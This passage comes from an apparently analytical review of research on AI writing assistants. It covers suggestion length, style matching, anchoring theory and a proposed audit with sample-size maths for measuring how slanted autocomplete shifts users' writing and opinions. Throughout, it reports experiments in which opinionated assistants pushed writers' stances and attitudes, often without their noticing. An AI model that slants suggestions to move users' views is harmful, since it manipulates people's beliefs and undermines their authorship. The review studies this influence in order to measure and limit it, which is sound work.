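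Explaining how the tool generates suggestions didn't make people more careful. The half of participants who watched a longer video with this explanation wrote letters with more errors than those who learned only how to use the tool (d = 0.67). Fewer people in the longer-video group were native English speakers (42% against 67%), which might explain part of the difference, although the researchers found no clear sign of this in the suggestions people accepted.

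A similar style could also make it harder to remember where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say which ideas and sentences had come from working with the AI. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the participant had done both alone. If people were right about 90% of the ideas in the fully solo case, they would be right about only 31% in the mixed one.

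Zindulka and colleagues explain this with a theory called source monitoring. People work out where a memory came from using clues, such as how the text was phrased and how much effort it took to produce, rather than from a reliable stored label. They tend to mistake fluent, familiar text for their own. A tool that copies the writer's style would remove one of these clues, but the experiment didn't vary style, so the effect of copying style on memory is still a prediction.

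If the prediction is right, style matching could make a slanted assistant more persuasive. Self-perception theory predicts a larger change in attitude, because the accepted words would feel more like the writer's own. Biased scanning predicts no such increase unless style matching also changes which reasons people look for. No experiment seems to have combined style matching with an opinionated assistant.

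Matching someone's style can also affect the content. When one participant supplied a story about the joy of gardening as a sample, the model suggested many metaphors for the cover letter, which ended up comparing better user engagement to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". When another participant supplied a science grant proposal, the suggestions focused on algorithms and improvements. The model seems to have picked up subject matter along with the style.

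How much this matters to writers may depend on what they value. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research in which academic writers cared most about owning their ideas, while creative writers cared most about the language. A tool that copies an academic's phrasing but supplies the argument would therefore protect the part of the work that matters less to academics.

### Sentences compared with paragraphs

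An earlier experiment, *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), did vary the length of suggestions. The researchers recruited 131 people through a university health system. Each person wrote one argumentative essay alone, one with suggestions of up to 30 tokens, and one with suggestions of up to 150 tokens. GPT-3 produced the suggestions, and participants had to press Tab to see five options. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and watched the sessions over video to make sure that nobody used other AI tools.

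| Difference from writing alone | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (20-point scale) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction (20-point scale) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Quality (1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Reported influence of the AI (20-point scale) | +5.07 | +5.91 |

This is the best evidence that shorter suggestions protect ownership. Limiting suggestions to a sentence reduced the loss of ownership by about a third. The remaining loss is equivalent to about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. That is close to the loss for the proposal in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even though the two studies used different models, tasks and participants.

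Shorter suggestions also had a drawback. Essays written with sentence suggestions were slightly worse than unassisted ones, while those written with paragraph suggestions were slightly better. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that switching between writing and judging single sentences breaks up a writer's train of thought. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu and Jakesch (2023) found a similar trade-off when 120 people played legislators' staff answering emails. Participants given sentence suggestions felt more in control, but those given complete drafts were faster and more satisfied, and other people judged their replies more helpful.

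The last row of the table is more relevant to belief, because it reports whether participants thought the AI's text had influenced their opinion on the topic. Reported influence was only about a seventh lower when suggestions were limited to a sentence, and that difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, a length limit does more to preserve writers' feeling of ownership than to protect their opinions from influence.

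The evidence is weak, though, because the experiments with opinionated assistants found that people often don't notice this kind of influence. Dhillon and colleagues also didn't measure opinions before and after writing, and they didn't slant the suggestions towards either side. Elsewhere, they describe the same question as measuring influence on the essay rather than on the writer's opinion.

### Longer prompts

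Joshi and Vogel tried to increase ownership by asking people to contribute more before the AI wrote anything. In their first experiment, 31 people produced short stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves. For each of the others, they wrote a prompt that GPT-3.5 turned into a story they couldn't edit. The researchers measured ownership with four questions similar to those Zhang and colleagues later used.

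| What the person wrote | Average ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

Longer prompts probably helped because people used them to decide what happened in the story. One participant noticed that ChatGPT produced "a story that is almost the same as mine" when given more words. But the benefit levelled off in a second experiment with 34 people, where prompts of at least 150, 175 and 200 words all produced ownership scores of about 4.5 to 4.7. Stories people wrote themselves scored 6.19. Even when their prompts were as long as the finished story, people didn't feel that it was fully theirs.

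These results also show that the AI's share of a text can be a poor measure of how much ownership people feel. In the prompt conditions, the model wrote the entire final story, yet people who had written long prompts reported about as much ownership as the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study who worked without style matching and typed roughly 70% of their texts. Stories and business documents are too different for an exact comparison, but people can seemingly feel similar ownership whether they supply most of the words or most of the ideas.

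A third experiment tested a way to encourage longer prompts without requiring them. People had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds, and the wait became shorter as they wrote more. Prompts averaged about 75 words with either delay, compared with 35 for an ordinary button, though most people wrote either fewer than 50 words or more than 150. Joshi and Vogel didn't measure ownership after each story this time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the delay also makes people feel more ownership.

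Giving the AI more input doesn't always keep it from distorting a writer's opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, AI exaggerated writers' political views most when they supplied a list of reasons, and less when they supplied only a number rating their agreement. Writers who list their reasons might well feel more ownership of the resulting paragraph, even though it expresses a more extreme view than theirs.

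### Whether any of these limits protect opinion

No published experiment seems to have varied the length of suggestions, or whether they appear on request, and compared writers' attitudes before and after, though several recent experiments test one part of this.

Some studies compare help on request with help that appears automatically. In *MindCopilot* (2026), 30 people preferred automatic help and found it less work. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) had 11 people write stories with an assistant that guessed what kind of help they needed when they stopped typing. It helped them explore ideas more than an assistant they had to prompt, but it also raised problems with timing and control. Both experiments suggest that having to ask for help has drawbacks for users, but neither measured whether the help affected their beliefs.

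*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) comes closer, because it varied when people could use a chatbot and examined the arguments in their essays. When people had enough time, getting access late seemed to reduce myside bias, the tendency to give reasons mainly for one's own side. People who had access only at the beginning didn't seem to benefit from working alone afterwards. These results give some support to the idea that writers should form a view before they see the AI's. But asking a chatbot questions differs from getting suggestions at the cursor, and a more balanced essay doesn't show whether its author's attitude changed.

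*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment to test whether students judge suggestions more carefully when they have to justify their decisions in writing. The students decide separately on eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. Researchers could use the same method with slanted suggestions. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes interfaces that make people engage with suggestions instead of just accepting them, but warns that even engaged writers might lose ownership or change their opinions.

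A length limit is probably not enough. The biased autocomplete that shifted attitudes offered about 24 words at a time, and 30 tokens of ordinary English is about 22 words. A one-sentence limit would barely have changed those suggestions.

Showing suggestions only on request is more promising, because writers could avoid them while they are still thinking and would probably see fewer of them. But Rismani and colleagues' participants most often used suggestions when they didn't know what to say next. If the same is true of opinion pieces, a suggestion on request would often reach writers who don't yet have a view of their own to compare it with.

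## Whether anchoring research predicts the size of the effect

A writer who has no opinion yet is much like someone guessing a number they don't know. Psychologists have studied such guesses for half a century and found that people's answers shift towards a number they have just considered. If suggestions work in the same way, anchoring research might predict how far a slanted assistant will shift what people write or believe.

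### A wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got the number 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

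The anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' judgements by the gap between the anchors they saw:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 that estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The index is easy to interpret if each answer is a weighted average:

answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

Without anchors, two randomly assigned groups would give about the same estimates, so with anchors their answers differ by w times the distance between the anchors. The index therefore equals w. In the United Nations example, the number on the wheel counted for about a third of the answer.

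An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman describe two groups of high school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but only 512 for students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise their estimate enough from there. The opening sentence of a draft might influence the rest in a similar way, whether the writer or the tool supplied it.

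### How large anchoring effects usually are

An anchor's effect may depend on how extreme it is, so researchers need a way to choose comparable anchors for different questions. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) had a calibration group answer without an anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of these questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, in a project with 36 samples and 6,344 people. Anchoring was one of ten psychological effects, out of 13 tested, that replicated consistently. The two clear failures both concerned political attitudes. Photographs containing an American flag didn't make people more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes didn't make them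 more supportive of the social system. An effect that is reliable for guesses about Mount Everest may not be reliable for opinions, although writing suggestions are much harder to overlook than a flag in a photograph.

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, with anchors of twice or about half the true length. On the six rivers analysed, estimates averaged 1,567 km longer with the high anchors. These rivers average roughly 2,500 km, so the anchors were about 3,750 km apart and the index is around 0.4. The researchers picked these six because they showed the strongest anchoring in a pretest, so a typical question would probably give a lower figure.

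*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, combines 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors. The average effect is g = 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884, and it remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary widely, and an estimated 94% of that variation comes from real differences between the effects rather than chance. The narrow confidence interval therefore applies to the average across studies, and is little help in predicting the result of a new experiment.

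Anchors also seem to affect preferences less than early research suggested. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up, and found a moderate overall effect. Preferences are closer to attitudes than factual guesses are, so this is a reason to expect a smaller effect than average from suggestions that concern opinions.

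### Why an anchor has this pull

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust their answer, but stop too soon. In a later version of this theory, people stop at the first value that seems plausible, so someone who starts at 65 stops near the top of the plausible range and someone who starts at 10 stops near the bottom.

Röseler and colleagues turned this idea into a formula, in which the total adjustment is the number of steps a person completes multiplied by the size of each step. Suppose somebody starts at 65 and moves down in four steps of 5 points, each taking two seconds. They reach 45 after eight seconds, but only 55 if they run out of time after four. People in a hurry should therefore stay closer to the anchor. The researchers couldn't confirm this in four experiments with 898 people, and they recommend discarding the current version of the theory.

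The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which holds that people who consider whether the answer might be 65 think of facts that fit a high number, and still have those facts in mind when they give their own estimate. This is very similar to biased scanning. If selective accessibility were well established, it would be a good reason to expect sentences to influence people in the same way as numbers.

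The evidence for the selective accessibility theory is poor, however. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, looked for a characteristic sign of the process in four experiments and used a different method in a fifth. None of the five showed evidence of the process. These results count against the theory's explanation of anchoring, which Harris and colleagues still consider a remarkably robust effect.

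Other researchers have tried to reconcile the two accounts. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people described adjusting from an anchor only when they had thought of it themselves. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, concluded that people also adjust from anchors an experimenter provides, but that this adjustment is harder to detect when people don't know whether to go up or down. Simmons and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary.

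*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered test with 1,968 people. The results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility. They also fit poorly with an "attitudinal" perspective, which explains anchoring with theories of persuasion and would have most directly linked anchoring to changes of opinion.

### The same calculation for writing suggestions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* provides the data for a rough counterpart of the index. The two assistants each moved the average post by 0.29 in opposite directions on a scale from −1 to 1, so the two groups of posts were 0.58 apart.

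The suggestions can be scored on the same scale. Judges rated 86% of the suggested full sentences as supporting the intended side and 8% as balanced. The remaining 6% either opposed that side or took no side. The favourable assistant's suggestions therefore averaged 0.80 if all of that 6% opposed the intended side, and 0.86 if none did. Assuming the critical assistant leaned equally far the other way, the two assistants' averages were between 1.60 and 1.72 apart.

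When an assistant finished a sentence the writer had started, only 62% of its suggestions supported the intended side and 19% were balanced. By the same reasoning, the two assistants are between 0.86 and 1.24 apart.

| Comparison | Gap between groups | Gap between anchors or suggestions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN | 20 points | 55 points | 0.36 |
| Posts, using full-sentence suggestions | 0.58 | 1.60 to 1.72 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
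| Posts, using suggestions that finished a sentence | 0.58 | 0.86 to 1.24 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Survey answers, using full-sentence suggestions | 0.35 | 1.60 to 1.72 | 0.20 to 0.22 |

The second row matches the wheel of fortune experiment almost exactly. The suggestions were also about as extreme as the anchors Jacowitz and Kahneman used. If the control group's posts followed a bell curve, the average full-sentence suggestions would fall at about the 10th and 94th percentiles.

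### Why the match proves little

The match depends on which suggestions go into the calculation. Writers saw both kinds of suggestion, so the true figure for the posts lies between 0.34 and 0.67. That range includes the results for the wheel of fortune and the rivers, but also many other possible results.

A bigger problem is that a writer who presses Tab puts the anchor itself into the post, whereas a person who hears the number 65 and answers 45 has produced a new number. The sentences that writers accepted whole can account for about 0.19 of the 0.58 gap. If the partly accepted sentences leaned as far as the suggestions that finished a sentence, they account for a further 0.2 to 0.3. Copying could therefore explain roughly 70% to 90% of the gap, leaving 0.1 or 0.2 for any influence on sentences that people wrote entirely themselves.

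This is an upper limit on copying, because writers supplied part of those mixed sentences themselves. The topics of the posts also suggest that copying matters a great deal. Bhat and colleagues found that when a topic's share of the suggestions was ten percentage points higher, its share was 6.4 points higher in the final text and 2.4 points higher in the text people typed themselves. Both figures partly reflect how popular each topic was anyway, so even the lower one doesn't measure influence alone.

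The suggestions also depended on what the writer had typed, whereas the number on the wheel of fortune didn't depend on what participants thought about the United Nations. The writer's opinion therefore affects the bottom of the fraction as well as the top.

Finally, people saw one number before each estimate but many suggestions during each post. If every suggestion pulled the writer 36% of the remaining distance towards the assistant's position, five of them would produce a pull of

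1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.89

If the effects of suggestions accumulate, each of five suggestions would need to pull the writer only about 8% of the way to produce a total of 0.35. A total that matches the wheel of fortune would therefore mean that a single suggestion is much weaker than a single anchor.

### Attitudes moved about half as far

Copying doesn't affect the survey answers, since nobody could answer by pressing Tab on a suggestion. Each assistant shifted attitudes by about d = 0.2 compared with the control group, and the two assistants' groups differed by about d = 0.41. The second figure is the one to compare with the meta-analysis's 0.825, which measures the difference between high and low anchors. Suggestions therefore had about half the effect of a typical anchor on attitudes. Their effect on the posts, which were about d = 1 apart, was slightly larger than that of a typical anchor.

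Half is still a rough figure, because answers of yes, neutral or no vary in a different way from guesses about a city's population. In the later experiment on standardised tests, autocomplete shifted attitudes by perhaps just under d = 0.4 compared with a control group. If another assistant shifted attitudes equally far in the opposite direction, the two assisted groups would differ by about 0.75, which is close to the anchoring average. Whether the match is poor or good therefore depends on which experiment is used.

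The size of the effect may also depend on the type of question. Most anchoring experiments ask for an open-ended number. In Röseler and colleagues' research, anchoring was clear in the two experiments that asked for one, but absent or inconsistent when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. Attitude surveys also use fixed options, so anchoring might affect responses to them less.

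### Warnings and trusted sources

Checking whether the same factors strengthen or weaken the effects of anchors and AI suggestions is more informative about whether suggestions work like anchors than comparing the sizes of the two effects, which is a weak test.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that anchors had less effect when they provided less information about the right answer. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise reports smaller effects for random numbers. Writers had no reason to think that the suggestions were random. Among those who shared the assistant's opinion, 84% said that it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and only 15% of those whose opinion it opposed disagreed with that description. Anchoring research therefore predicts that an assistant will influence people fairly strongly if they trust it, and less after they learn that it is biased.

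The two notices in the second autocomplete experiment didn't detectably weaken the suggestions' effect. This seems to count against the prediction, but findings on warnings in anchoring research are mixed. Both the meta-analysis and the metastudy report that debiasing, a general term for attempts to help people resist an anchor, reduces the effect. But when Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) repeated an experiment from Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they found evidence that warning people in advance does not change how far they adjust from anchors they thought of themselves.

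The warning's failure therefore fits some of the anchoring evidence, but either outcome would have fitted some of it. The autocomplete result would have been a better test if the notice had clearly lowered people's trust in the suggestions. Anchoring research would then have predicted a smaller shift, and finding that the shift was no smaller would have counted seriously against that research.

### Rejected suggestions

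Anchoring research is better at explaining how a suggestion could influence someone who rejects it than at predicting the size of the effect. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number they saw, so they had usually rejected that number before it influenced them. This fits Dolan's report of a shift among people who accepted no suggestions, although those people chose for themselves whether to accept any.

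However, the person has to consider the anchor for it to have an effect. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* argues that unrelated numbers people merely happen to see don't reliably affect their answers, and cites research by Shanks and colleagues (2020) that reached the same conclusion. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, people dismissed most of the suggestions they didn't accept within half a second. That leaves little time to consider a ten-word phrase, so such suggestions might have hardly any effect. A rejected sentence that someone has read and argued with might have much more.

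Anchoring also predicts that writers will move only towards the suggestion. But some writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews, such as P12, took up a suggestion's topic and argued against its stance. A single number can't prompt this response, because it can't both introduce a topic and take a side on it.

### Reading compared with writing

If seeing an anchor is enough to cause the shift, people who read the assistant's arguments in a list should shift about as much as people who see them as autocomplete. In the experiment on standardised tests, the list had a weaker effect than autocomplete. People read the list before they wrote, so anchoring could still explain the difference if its effect fades quickly.

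The metastudy provides some evidence against that explanation, because putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. But a page break adds only seconds and writing an essay takes minutes, so this doesn't rule out fading over a longer period. The difference in results between the list and the suggestions is easier to explain if writing adds something to the effect of reading, but the two differed in too many ways for the comparison to count heavily against anchoring.

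### Firm opinions and hurried writers

In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question were less susceptible to anchors. Similarly, writers who know what they want to say seem to get less from suggestions. This agreement isn't very informative, since almost any theory of influence would predict that people with firm views are harder to influence.

The weighted-average formula's more distinctive prediction is that people who disagree with the assistant should move further than people who agree with it. Suppose the assistant is at 0.8 on the scale and its pull is w = 0.2. A supporter at 0.5 is 0.3 away and should move by 0.06. An opponent at −0.5 is 1.3 away and should move by 0.26, more than four times as far. In reactive writing, by contrast, writers mostly accept what they already agree with, so opponents should use less of the assistant's text and perhaps move less.

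In the 2023 experiment, opponents accepted less, which fits reactive writing, but acceptance isn't the same as a change of attitude. The second autocomplete experiment recorded opinions in advance, so its data could be used to test whether opponents or supporters moved further, if the analysis used the control group to account for extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. Opponents might still move less than the formula predicts if they hold their views more firmly, because w would be lower for them.

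The index for the 2023 posts, measured against the full-sentence suggestions, is about 0.46 for the fastest writers and 0.24 for those who took four to six minutes. At first, this difference looks like good evidence for adjustment.

But nobody assigned these writers to hurry, and pressing Tab itself helps writers finish sooner. Röseler and colleagues did assign time pressure at random. In the river experiment, people with a two-minute limit spent a median of 124 seconds on the questions, compared with 266 seconds without one, but the anchors didn't affect them detectably more. They also didn't report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. In the metastudy, however, giving people an additional mental task made anchoring stronger. The difference between fast and slow writers may therefore reflect how much they copied rather than how far they adjusted from the anchor.

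### Anchors made of words

Nearly all of this research uses numbers. Röseler and colleagues describe one exception, in which Yik and colleagues (2019) gave people verbal anchors and had them work out the feelings of characters in stories. The anchors had a stronger effect under time pressure. This suggests that an anchor doesn't have to be a number, though participants were judging the characters' feelings rather than giving their own opinions.

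A writer's edits can also look like insufficient adjustment. When P7 deleted "overall" from a suggested sentence, the edit left a weaker version of the assistant's claim. Without the suggestion, P7 might have written something more doubtful, or might have chosen exactly the same claim. We can't tell which from one session.

Translators who correct machine output could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could give two groups different but accurate drafts of the same passage and measure how much of the difference remains after correction. Because everyone would be translating the same original, the remaining difference would come from the drafts. That difference wouldn't necessarily be a bias. Letting a random number change an estimate is a mistake, but a translator who keeps a good sentence saves time and loses nothing. Writers can also accept good suggestions without losing anything, so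 this kind of measure can show how much a tool influences them, but not how much of that influence they would regret.

### Defaults as a yardstick

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* compares suggestions with defaults, the options people get if they don't choose another. Bhat and colleagues also think a default effect may explain why writers accept sentences they only loosely agree with. Their participant P10 described suggestions as "more like a default".

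A default takes effect when a person does nothing, but an inline suggestion enters the draft only if the writer accepts it, and disappears if the writer keeps typing. Suggestions still resemble defaults in that accepting one can take less thought than composing a sentence. A tool that writes a complete paragraph for the person to correct, as in the experiment with UK adults, is much closer to a true default.

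It is also hard to predict the size of the effect from the comparison with defaults. Defaults affect how many people end up with an option. To turn that into a change of stance, researchers would need to know how slanted the accepted text was and what the writer would have written instead. The copying calculation does roughly this and shows that accepting suggestions could explain most of the change in the posts. Acceptance can't explain the survey answers, because people can keep a default without coming to believe in it.

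### Persuasion as a yardstick

Persuasion research has the advantage of measuring opinions directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Five of the estimates came from conversations and seven from single messages. On average, language models were about as persuasive as people, with a difference of g = 0.02. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.08.

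The 0.02 is the difference between AI and human persuaders, so it doesn't show how much either changes minds. The studies also varied considerably, and some asked people how effective a message seemed rather than whether it had changed their opinion. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type of conversation and the subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies, but with only 12 estimates, such a close fit could easily be a coincidence.

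Individual experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. The chatbots that Orchinik and Rand tested moved people by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale without a warning. The opinionated assistants of 2023 moved survey answers by about 9% of the scale, and autocomplete suggestions about standardised tests moved them by about 11%. These figures come from different topics and questions, and the 2023 survey had only three possible answers, so their order means little. But they suggest that a few minutes with a slanted autocomplete can shift opinions about as much as a conversation with a chatbot that openly argues for one side.

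For that reason, persuasion research is a better guide than anchoring research to how much opinions will change. It is still incomplete, because some warnings roughly halved the influence of chatbots, while the notices about autocomplete had no detectable effect. The comparison with the list of arguments is more useful, because the effect of reading the arguments was measured on the same topic and scale as the effect of autocomplete. Autocomplete had a larger effect, so a forecast based only on how convincing the arguments are would probably have been too low.

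Anchoring research gave good reason to expect that optional suggestions would pull people towards them, and that rejecting a suggestion wouldn't fully cancel its influence. But it doesn't provide an effect size that carries over to a new assistant. Varying the assistant's slant is one way to find out whether it could. If the weighted-average formula holds, halving the slant should halve the shift. The shift would fall by less than half if writers instead accept more from a moderate assistant because they find less to disagree with.

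## What a limit on suggestions would have to measure

Research on anchoring and persuasion cannot predict how far a new assistant will shift what its users write and believe, so a designer who limits suggestions has to measure whether the limit works. Some features of a suggestion, such as its length, are easy to measure but predict its influence poorly.

### Nine possible measures

Earlier experiments provide a counterexample for nearly every measure a designer might choose:

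| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion length | How much text the tool can insert at once | Williams-Ceci and colleagues' biased autocomplete shifted attitudes with only about 24 words at a time |
| AI share of text | How many of the final words came from accepted suggestions | Attitudes reportedly shifted even among people who accepted none of that autocomplete |
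| Psychological ownership | Whether the writer feels that the text is theirs | Style matching raised ownership in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but people also accepted more AI text |
| Edit distance | How many characters or words differ between two versions | Claude Haiku reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars by rewording a short passage |
| Similarity of meaning | Whether a text as a whole stays close to an earlier version | Most of Sourati and colleagues' rewrites scored above 0.95 out of 1, yet classifiers more often mistook Republican authors for Democrats |
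| Stance | Which side the text takes | P12, whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed, took up a suggestion's topic but argued against it |
| Topics | Which subjects the text covers | In the gun experiment, messages for and against background checks counted as the same topic |
| Attitude straight after writing | What position the writer reports holding | Restaurant reviews became more positive without a clear change in the writers' ratings |
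| Attitude weeks later | Whether a change of opinion lasts | The same changes to the text. No experiment with inline suggestions seems to have used this measure |

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It is easy to misread because its meaning depends on who wrote the first draft. A writer whose draft is barely changed by a tool has probably kept control of it, but a writer who barely changes the tool's draft may have agreed with it or may not have checked it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the median similarity between an AI paragraph and the writer's edited version was 0.96 (1 means identical), yet readers found the approved paragraphs more extreme than the writers' own.

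A limit meant to protect both content and belief needs at least the measures of stance, topics and attitude. The other measures can help explain a result. For example, if a limit reduces the AI share of text but attitudes shift as much as before, the influence probably doesn't depend on accepted text.

### Why one document can't reveal influence

Suppose two people submit identical posts that criticise social media for spreading fake news and harming mental health. Both accepted the same suggestions, which make up half of each post. One had already planned to make these points and used the suggestions to save typing. The other, like P15 in the interviews, had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The suggestions influenced the second writer far more, but a reader couldn't tell this from the posts.

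Influence is the difference between what a person wrote with suggestions and what the same person would have written without them. Nobody can observe both, because a writer who has read the suggestions can't start again as if they hadn't. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the average influence on stance across a group:

influence = mean stance with suggestions − mean stance without suggestions

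By this definition, each assistant in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* had an influence of about 0.29 towards its own side, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Researchers have also tried to approximate the missing text without a control group. In the experiment with UK adults, each writer finished their own paragraph before seeing the AI's version. This comparison works well for a tool that rewrites finished drafts, but inline suggestions appear while the writer is still deciding what to say.

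*Inspo* (2023) tested a tool that offers suggestions from AI and from crowd workers. It used the writing logs to estimate how much people typically write in a few minutes, as a baseline for how much they write after reading a suggestion. The researchers picked a random moment in a working session, measured how much the document changed over the next three or five minutes, and repeated this 1,000 times. But people don't read suggestions at random moments. Someone who has just sat down to work may both look at a suggestion and write a lot, even if the suggestion had no effect. Withholding suggestions at random avoids this problem.

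### An audit that withholds suggestions

Suppose a company wants to know whether its editor affects users' opinions about closing main streets to cars. It recruits volunteers and asks for their views on many subjects, including this one. A few weeks later, they begin a series of short writing tasks in the editor, some about the street closures. The software withholds suggestions in a random subset of the tasks.

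Turning suggestions on in some sessions and off in others lets researchers compare assisted and unassisted texts by the same person. This works less well for measuring attitudes, because an opinion formed in one session carries over to the next. If Monday's suggestions change a writer's mind, Tuesday's unassisted text will probably reflect the change, and the audit will underestimate the influence. Some volunteers, chosen at random, should never get suggestions. Comparing them with volunteers who always get suggestions would give the cleanest estimate of the effect on attitudes.

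The software logs every suggestion it shows, including those the writer ignores, and how long each stays on screen. In the other sessions, it generates and logs suggestions without showing them. Researchers can then compare the slant of the suggestions with the stance of unassisted texts, and check whether writers moved toward that slant.

Judges rate the stance of each text without knowing whether its writer had suggestions. They also label its topics from a list the researchers drew up in advance. The volunteers answer the attitude question again right after their last session and about two months later, each time among unrelated questions.

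Before any suggestions appear, the researchers have to decide which texts to analyse. If they instead searched users' ordinary emails for mentions of street closures, the suggestions might lead more people to mention the subject. The emails written with and without suggestions would then come from different kinds of writers, making the comparison unfair. Assigning the subject avoids this, although people may write less naturally.

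An average can also hide influence. Liu and colleagues found that language models tend to exaggerate moderate opinions on both sides of a question. If an assistant makes supporters more favourable and opponents more critical by the same amount, the mean stance won't change. Because the volunteers gave their opinions beforehand, researchers can calculate the influence separately for supporters, opponents and the undecided.

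The effect may also depend on how people normally write. In the experiment with UK adults, AI made writers seem 18.3 points more confident if their own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant, but only 2.6 points more if those paragraphs had already seemed very sure.

To test a limit, the audit needs another group of writers who see only suggestions that comply with it. The limit works to the extent that these writers' texts and attitudes shift less than those of writers who see ordinary suggestions.

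### How many writers the audit needs

The number of writers needed depends on the smallest effect the company wants to detect. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the 5% significance level. With n writers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages, the typical size of chance errors, is √(2/n) standard deviations.

An estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

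n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | Comparable result | Writers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shift in posts in the 2023 experiment | 63 |
| 0.2 | Shift in attitudes in the 2023 experiment | About 390 |
| 0.1 | Half of that shift in attitudes | About 1,570 |
| 0.05 | A quarter of that shift in attitudes | About 6,300 |

Halving the effect a study must detect quadruples the number of writers it needs. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny for any one person, but it could matter in a tool with millions of users. If opinions follow a bell curve and are evenly split, it would move about two people in every 100 from one side to the other.

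These figures count writers rather than texts, because texts by the same person tend to express similar opinions.

Testing a limit on suggestions takes more people than testing the assistant. If ordinary suggestions shift attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations and limited ones by 0.1, the difference between the two groups is 0.1. Detecting that difference takes about 1,570 writers per group, compared with about 390 to detect the 0.2 shift against a group with no suggestions.

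The sample also has to be larger because some volunteers won't answer the later survey. If 30% drop out, a group must start with about 560 people to end with 390. Surveying people before the audit reduces the number needed. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half of the variance and so halves the required sample.

A company might not want to switch off suggestions for half of its volunteers. If it switches them off for only one in ten, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 3,500 people without suggestions and 31,400 with them. Google could probably recruit that many Gmail users, but a small company couldn't.

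Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that a limit works. With 390 writers per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true effect of 0.1. With 6,300 per group, it extends about 0.035. The company or a regulator should therefore set an acceptable range of influence in advance and approve the limit only if the whole interval falls within it.

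### Objections to the audit

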